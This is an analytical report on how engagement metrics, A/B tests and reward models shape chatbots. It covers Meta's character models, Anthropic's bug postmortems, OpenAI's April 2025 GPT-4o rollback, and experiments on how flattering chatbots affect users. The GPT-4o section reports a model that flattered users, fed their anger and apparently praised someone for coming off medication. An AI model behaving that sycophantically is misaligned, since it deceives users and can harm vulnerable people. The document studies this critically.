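The case in which Volichenko testified, brought by American states, was settled before a verdict, so it did not decide who was right about the research. Meta agreed to the settlement with 47 states in August 2026, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The agreement also restricts teenagers' access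 to features such as beauty filters and like counts. In a separate case, a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta for a young user's addiction, and Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

More documents made public in October 2026 show that Meta rejected internal proposals to study its effects on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. A senior Meta analyst had earlier defended keeping user research private, telling a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Misrepresentation is a real risk, but when research is kept private, outsiders first learn the results from people suing the company.

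### Does continued use show that people benefit?

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. On this view, people who open Instagram every day know far more about what it does for them than a researcher can learn from three questions about mood. They may use it to find work, follow the news or keep in touch with family, and accept feeling slightly more anxious in return. They could delete the app at any time, and most of the people who left Facebook in 2018 chose to return.

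Survey answers have weaknesses too, because respondents face no consequences for what they say and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often answer quite differently when a company asks whether they like a post than when it asks whether the post is good for the world.

The opposing view is that much use comes from habit or from pressure to be where everyone else is. Someone might return to Facebook after a month away because they value it or because they have a strong habit. The best evidence for social pressure is that the students wanted money to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay for everyone to leave together.

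According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when it was on by default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of users would keep whichever setting they were given, so we can infer almost nothing from their behaviour about which they prefer. But the other 65% made the effort to bring the counts back, which suggests that most people wanted them.

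Use is therefore better evidence of value when it takes some effort, when people could easily do something else, and when they aren't there mainly because others are. Similarly, participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that long comments and bookmarks are better than quick reactions at predicting whether people will keep using a platform. In 2012 YouTube began to count the time people spent watching as well as their clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back. Watch time helped YouTube predict use, but it didn't show whether that use was good for people.

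### What surveys and quality signals add

Most large platforms now combine engagement with other signals. One is a quality score, which rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example as clickbait or as informative. Workshop participants generally believed that many such scores raise long-run use, and the long holdouts at Facebook and YouTube support this belief.

Another kind is a short survey in which users answer a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used these. The company chooses whom to ask at random, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group of people who do most of the clicking. Few people see each survey, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

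These predictions are rough. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so its model explains only about 4% of the variation. The predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Facebook also found that posts that attract people from across the political spectrum tend to be higher quality than posts popular with only one side. Clicks on the small "X" that removes a post were another useful signal. When Facebook used them to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

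A survey about a single post can reward whatever pleases people at that moment, including flattery from a chatbot. Companies could instead ask about well-being directly, but they would need a very large test. If leaving Facebook altogether improves mood by 0.06 standard deviations, one change to the ranking will probably do far less. Suppose it does a tenth as much. By the same sample-size rule as before, with σ equal to 1, the number of completed surveys needed in each group is:

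n ≈ 16 / 0.006² ≈ 444,000

Only the largest platforms could collect that many answers, and even they could hardly do it for each of the thousands of changes they test in a year.

Narrower questions work better than questions about general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that general well-being was very difficult to raise. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. A company can also focus on the people most at risk. Researchers have described a change to YouTube's recommendations that aims to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who see the most of it, rather than for the average user.

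Cunningham and colleagues argue that platforms could use such signals much more, partly because many of them also increase long-run use. This is the easy case, since the company and its users both eventually gain. Instagram's break reminder was harder, because it could succeed only if teenagers used the app less. Even with a better forecast of engagement, someone at the company would have had to decide how much use it was willing to lose.

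## How do AI labs use release and testing?

AI labs, the companies that develop AI models, test and release chatbots much as web companies test and release websites. The main difference is that a lab can also train the next version of its chatbot on how users reacted to the last one. Behaviour that users reward then becomes more common even if nobody planned it, whereas the online shop uses its A/B test only to choose between two buttons that people designed.

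### Tools and staff from consumer technology

In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which sold software for A/B tests and feature flags. Bloomberg put the price at $1.1 billion, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was already a customer. OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that the software had played "a central role" in how it shipped products.

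Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, who had led consumer engineering at Meta for a decade, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Raji reported to Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who had also spent more than ten years at Meta and had run the Facebook app, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026).

OpenAI said at the time that Statsig would keep operating independently and serving its customers. Eight months later, the analytics company Amplitude took over Statsig's brand, customers and platform (Skates, *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership*). Amplitude told investors in May 2026 that OpenAI kept Statsig's staff and still runs the software for its own products. In MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026), the head of a rival testing company called what Amplitude got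 "a race car without a driver". The transferred customers brought in about $17 million a year, according to Amplitude (2026), so OpenAI probably paid mainly for the people and the software.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that Simo became a part-time adviser in July 2026 because of illness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026).

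These facts show where OpenAI got its testing tools and some of its managers, but they are not evidence that it uses the same metrics as Facebook to make decisions.

### From offline scores to a live test

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a company develops a chatbot by testing it on live users. It describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. It tested the first seven mainly in-house and opened the product to the public in July 2024. Two of the researchers have since moved to OpenAI and one to xAI.

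Meta first evaluated each version offline, without exposing the public to it. It ran standard benchmarks in knowledge, maths and coding, and measured faults such as needless refusals, lecturing and repeated phrases. Before the launch, people compared the new model's responses with the old one's. Automated safety checks and testers who tried to provoke harmful answers could block a version.

The live A/B test came next. Meta usually gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and compared them for a week. Nie and colleagues cite the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu for this step, and the method is the one that web companies use. Two metrics decided the result:

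breadth = share of days on which a person used the product, averaged over everyone in the group

depth = total use ÷ number of people who used the product at all

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 people send two messages a week and another 50 send 20, so depth is 11 messages a week. If a new version drives away half of the light users, depth rises 27%, to 14, although nobody writes more. Breadth would fall, so Meta needed both metrics.

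### How users' reactions become training

A week's engagement is too coarse to train a model with, because training needs a score for each response. Meta therefore built a reward model, a second language model that predicts which of two responses people will find more engaging. It learned from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then:

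probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response should beat another 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher.

Meta repeated a cycle for each version. It collected recent conversations, removed those that failed its privacy and safety checks, and picked a varied sample in which no character supplied more than 3%. For each conversation, Meta had the most suitable of several models write multiple responses. It then trained the chat model to imitate the highest-scoring response, if that response scored high enough. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote its own responses, and Meta adjusted it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Meta then ran the offline and live tests, and used conversations with the released version in the next cycle.

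Frequent releases help this process because training data goes out of date. In one A/B test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version beat one trained on conversations with earlier versions by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Reward models also needed recent data. When annotators chatted with the characters directly, reward models trained on older data predicted the annotators' preferences with 50% to 55% accuracy, which is close to chance. Training on the new data raised accuracy to between 61% and 67%.

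Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but found them unsafe to use directly in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so training on thumbs-ups would reward flattery, a problem OpenAI had with its 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users also tend not to give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the model would learn to give a long answer instead of asking.

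Meta used these predictions only to help choose which responses the chat model should imitate, which weakened their influence. Engagement still affected the training because annotators also judged which response was more engaging.

Unlike a checkout button, a model can pick up habits from users, and training can strengthen habits that nobody rewarded. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so using more emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

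### Eight versions after the launch

The table gives the results for the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old one's, so 50% means the two versions tied. One column uses conversations with the public, and the other uses conversations with Meta's staff and contractors.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model, public conversations | Reward model, internal conversations |
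|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report gains in seven of the eight versions, which is true of each metric separately. Six versions improved both metrics, and four of those had statistically significant gains in both. This is still a much better success rate than at Microsoft, where one idea in three succeeded, though each of these versions combined many changes that had already passed offline tests.

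Some of the gains came from new features. In version 9, letting users ask characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's improvement.

Multiplying the eight results gives a total gain of 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Those totals would be right only if every gain lasted and none was due to chance, and Meta reports no holdout group that stayed on an old version. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that better models did not account for all of the product's growth.

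### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the best score on public conversations, where the reward model rated its responses higher 70.7% of the time. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth hardly changed. The fall in depth was barely statistically significant, but Meta had expected a clear improvement.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model overrated. A reward model is most reliable for responses like those it was trained on, but reinforcement learning favors any response that scores highly, including unfamiliar ones that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal conversations in the second reward-model test, which was a warning sign.

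Meta now aims to keep the win rate below 65%. Its results give little support for that limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and had the two largest gains in breadth. A large gap between the two tests looks like a better warning sign, since the gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But one failure among eight versions is too little evidence to establish either rule.

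The A/B test worked as intended here. Version 12 produced less engagement, so the test revealed a fault that the main offline score had hidden. If training had instead produced a response style that raised engagement but harmed users, it would have looked like a success in the same test.

### What Meta measured

Besides engagement, Meta tracked refusals, tone, formatting and how well characters followed their creators' instructions. In conversations where testers mildly challenged the characters, the share of responses that broke an instruction fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

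The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. This increase doesn't show whether users found the characters more encouraging or whether the characters became too agreeable.

Nie and colleagues give good evidence that a company can train a chatbot to hold people's attention for a week. They write that the product supports entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they don't report any measure of users' well-being, or whether users felt less lonely, saw friends less often or regretted the time they spent. They describe safety checks but don't publish how often harmful responses got past them. All the live results cover seven days, so even the 19.4% gain in depth might have faded a month later.

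### Can a lab predict the live result?

Offline scores often fail to predict the results of a live test. A new model can pass its benchmarks without improving results with real users, which Tribbia calls the "eval-engagement gap". Versions 11 and 12 of Meta's characters had almost identical scores on a general knowledge benchmark (85.2% and 85.1%) and the same score on a set of difficult maths problems, but one raised depth by 18.2% and the other lowered it.

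Benchmark scores and engagement can diverge even when the benchmark is sound, because a benchmark measures whether a model can do a task, while engagement depends on what people choose to do. For example, a model that answers a question correctly the first time may receive fewer messages than one that needs three attempts.

Another group at Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), tried to predict live results directly in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They first trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate how likely a user was to start another session within six hours. They then had each new version of an assistant respond to the same 4,832 conversations and averaged the classifier's scores. Finally, they used earlier A/B tests to learn how to predict differences in engagement over seven days from differences in these scores.

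They fixed the method and tested it on 113 later comparisons from eight experiments. To judge it, they used the F1 score, which rewards finding real effects and penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (effects predicted + significant effects found in the live tests)

| | Classifier score alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

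The improvement is large, and Meta made every prediction before the corresponding experiment began. But Li and colleagues decided how to analyse the predictions after the results were known, which left some room to choose an analysis that favoured the method. The method also worked less well when the two models were similar in general capability, which is probably when a lab most needs help choosing between them.

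Each live test takes a week and competes with other tests for users, so a good forecast lets a lab discard weak versions earlier, without exposing users to them. Li and colleagues suggest using the method to choose among candidates before a live test, including versions of the same model with different instructions. They still rely on A/B tests for the launch decision.

The method predicts only engagement. Engagement can rise because answers get worse, as it did in Bing's faulty test, so predicting it more accurately does not make it a better goal.

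### Faults that real use reveals

Live use also benefits users by exposing faults that the lab can fix. Meta found from its traffic that the characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Its reward model had made the problem worse by favouring English responses. Meta trained both the reward model and the model behind the characters on examples of the failure, and the error rate fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of hard test conversations. It also found that some responses got stuck repeating themselves, and cut the rate of these loops in live traffic by 57.8%.

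Users can also reveal faults in the systems that run a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three separate bugs made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025, although Anthropic had not deliberately changed the models' quality.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared when a change to how Claude selects each piece of text triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares code for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic uses alongside other hardware to run Claude.

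Anthropic learned of the problem from user complaints. The first reports, in early August, looked like the usual mix of feedback, and the company began to investigate only when they persisted. Complaints jumped after the traffic change on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic's benchmarks and canary releases had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

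A simple calculation shows why a benchmark can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and the bug lowers this to 60% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. By the same sample-size rule as for A/B tests, the number of questions needed for each version is:

n ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0016² = 1,000,000

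A canary release has the same difficulty. It quickly catches a fault that crashes computers, such as CrowdStrike's, but a slightly worse answer triggers no alert. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live systems.

In spring 2026, users again noticed a decline in Claude Code before Anthropic explained it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. It had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug had then repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. Finally, an instruction to write less had lowered the quality of its code. Anthropic's usual tests had not caught the effect of this instruction, but a broader set run during the investigation found a 3% drop.

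In the first of these changes, Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed, then reversed the decision after users said they preferred quality. The company could measure the time saved straight away, but it learned what users thought of the tradeoff only after the release.

The company responsible wrote both reviews, and they cover only faults that somebody noticed. Users can recognise a wrong character or a forgetful coding tool, but they are much less likely to complain about a wrong answer that is pleasant to read.

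### When AI writes the lab's code

AI now also writes most of the code at some labs. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, the company added over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as it did in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line.

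These figures measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than the amount of finished work, as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Skates also argues that teams now produce code faster than they can understand its effects, though Amplitude sells software to solve that problem.

If a lab releases more changes as a result, it has less time to watch each one and more possible causes to check when users complain. Using AI to write more tests and investigate faults faster may make up for some of this. But an AI reviewer still needs evidence that something is wrong, and in both of Anthropic's reviews the first evidence came from users.

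## What did tests miss when ChatGPT became too agreeable?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version had done well in a live A/B test, but it flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This behavior is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Withdrawing the update solved only part of the problem, because the version OpenAI restored was also too agreeable.

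OpenAI published the first of the two main accounts of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. For the second, published in The New York Times later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch.

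### How changes that looked good went wrong together

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. During reinforcement learning, the company scores responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

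Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest response 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Training favours the response with the higher weighted average score.

| Signals in use | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal (80%) and one new signal (20%) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
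| Main signal (60%) and both new signals (20% each) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A team that tested each new signal separately would find no problem, because the flattering response beats the honest one only when the team adds both signals.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. Employees gave The New York Times a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who also blamed the standing instructions the model received at launch. The brief adds that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent checks, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

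### A test that measured what training rewarded

OpenAI chose the handful of candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety, then gave them to a small number of users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among its researchers. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In its account, OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but it doesn't say how much return visits counted in this decision.

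OpenAI's test was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked. When Meta tested version 12 of its AI characters with live users, the test exposed responses that the reward model had overrated. OpenAI's test could have caught a similar mistake about what people enjoy. But if people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their approval should also do well in a test that measures their approval.

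OpenAI's other checks did not measure sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's written rules already prohibited sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process tested for neither. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A lab can, for example, give every new version the same bad business plan and check whether the response points out the flaws.

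### What the testers noticed

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls a "vibe check". According to The New York Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. That would mean nobody had described the problem clearly enough to make the risk obvious, whereas the employees say the team had named the problem and managers overruled the team. The employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so neither account settles the question. In both accounts, testers had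 doubts and OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the test had responded well.

Trusting a test over an expert's instinct is often sensible when the expert is predicting how users will react, because an A/B test can measure that. Microsoft's designers, for example, were wrong to doubt the value of darker text on Bing. OpenAI's testers were instead describing how the model behaved. Users could like HH even if it was too flattering, so the favourable test result did not show that the testers were wrong.

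### From release to reversal

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT said that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which it appeared to say it was proud of someone for coming off their medication. These examples don't show how often the model responded this way.

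By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to the company's focus on short-term feedback. It also reports that 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week.

People in the test liked HH, but the public seemed to hate it, and the reason for the difference is not obvious. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have liked HH. If so, the A/B test measured users' preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to base its decision on them.

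Users may also tire of flattery. Fortune quotes a commenter who thought that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Another possibility is a kind of interference, in which praise means less once people see the chatbot praising everyone. Few could have noticed this while only a small test group had the new version. OpenAI has not published the test's results, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

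### The version that came back

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written on the Sunday after the release that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. That Friday, he had agreed with a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

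An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it cannot show whether the current one has already drifted from earlier versions. Suppose an older model flattered users in 10% of its replies, the March version in 25%, and the April version in 30%. A test of April's version against March's would show an increase of five percentage points. Returning to March's version would reverse that increase but not the earlier one of 15 points. Adding a sycophancy metric to the A/B test would not solve this, because March's version would still be the baseline.

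A lab can avoid the problem by giving every version the same questions and comparing the answers with a fixed standard. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

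The models included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so sycophancy was a concern before either of the 2025 updates. The 51% figure is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, and a model that judged these disputes at random would also side with the poster about half the time. Their tests on general advice are better evidence that the models favour users, because in those tests the models approved of people's actions more often than human advisers did.

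### Harm that took longer to see

In March, before OpenAI released HH to the public, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The New York Times reported on nearly 50 people who had mental health crises, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These individual cases do not measure the effect of the April update. HH was the default for only a few days, and some of the conversations began earlier. A California teenager who died in April, for example, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

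The cases give reason to look beyond single replies. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that one mention of depressive thoughts may mean little, while a growing number over several months could signal serious risk. A test that scores one conversation at a time would miss that trend.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn the obviously flattering version within days, but the safer default came more than three months later.

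Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In October, Altman announced a version that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it. That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This shows that OpenAI still had a commercial reason to make its models more flattering again, but not that it did so.

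The episode shows that a company can run A/B tests, benchmarks and expert reviews and still launch a model it regrets within days. Fast release helped expose the obvious flattery and let OpenAI withdraw the model quickly. The episode doesn't show how much sycophancy harms people, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of how users of different versions fared.

### Does flattering advice change people's judgment?

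Cheng and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real dispute from their own past with one of two versions of an AI model. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and moral, and the other as unreasonable and immoral.

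Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how the sycophantic replies affected these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
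| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making the tone warmer or labelling the reply as AI-generated did not significantly change these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one.

In the live chat, participants also rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. A company that chose between the two versions by these ratings would pick the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

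The main limit is that the experiments compared an approving AI with a critical one, so some of the difference could come from the critical AI persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. People in the live chat may also have been right about their own disputes, since the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. The study measured intentions just after a single conversation, so it cannot show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

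Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's experiments measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that flattery may distort people's judgment less when it is compared with a neutral answer.

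### Several weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

By the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. A likely reason is that they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by friends and family. The neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than their AI on how well understood they felt, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points.

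The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. They found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

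People's first ratings of a friendly chatbot can overstate how much they will enjoy it later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 2,028 British adults, who talked to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

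People's attachment did not fade in the same way. Those who talked to warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale, and this gap grew over the month. Yet four weeks of conversations did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

A short A/B test may overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot. A longer test based on return visits may not correct the mistake if people keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because participants talked to the AI on a set schedule instead of choosing when to return. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, since a friendly chatbot can still disagree.

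### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the month-long study of 981 people before the April update. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

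People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers accounted for participants' loneliness at the start, but they did not randomly assign how long each person used ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended halfway through the study might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT helped, because there was no comparison group that didn't use it and the season could also have made a difference.

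The random comparison of text and voice shows why time spent can be misleading. Participants used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent, but this advantage shrank with heavier use. Comparing people with equal usage also leaves out any effect the voice could have by leading them to use ChatGPT for longer.

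*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned the amount of use at random. It recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and asked them to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. As in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, both groups took a break to limit the effect of participants' expectations.

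The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in that group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. However, about 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

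Two weeks after the experiment, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Participants who had taken the longer break also reported using AI less than the other group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in use.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier correlation, but the effect is small and uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, so chance may have inflated the result. About 14% of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the longer break. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results, but it could only account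 for differences the researchers had measured.

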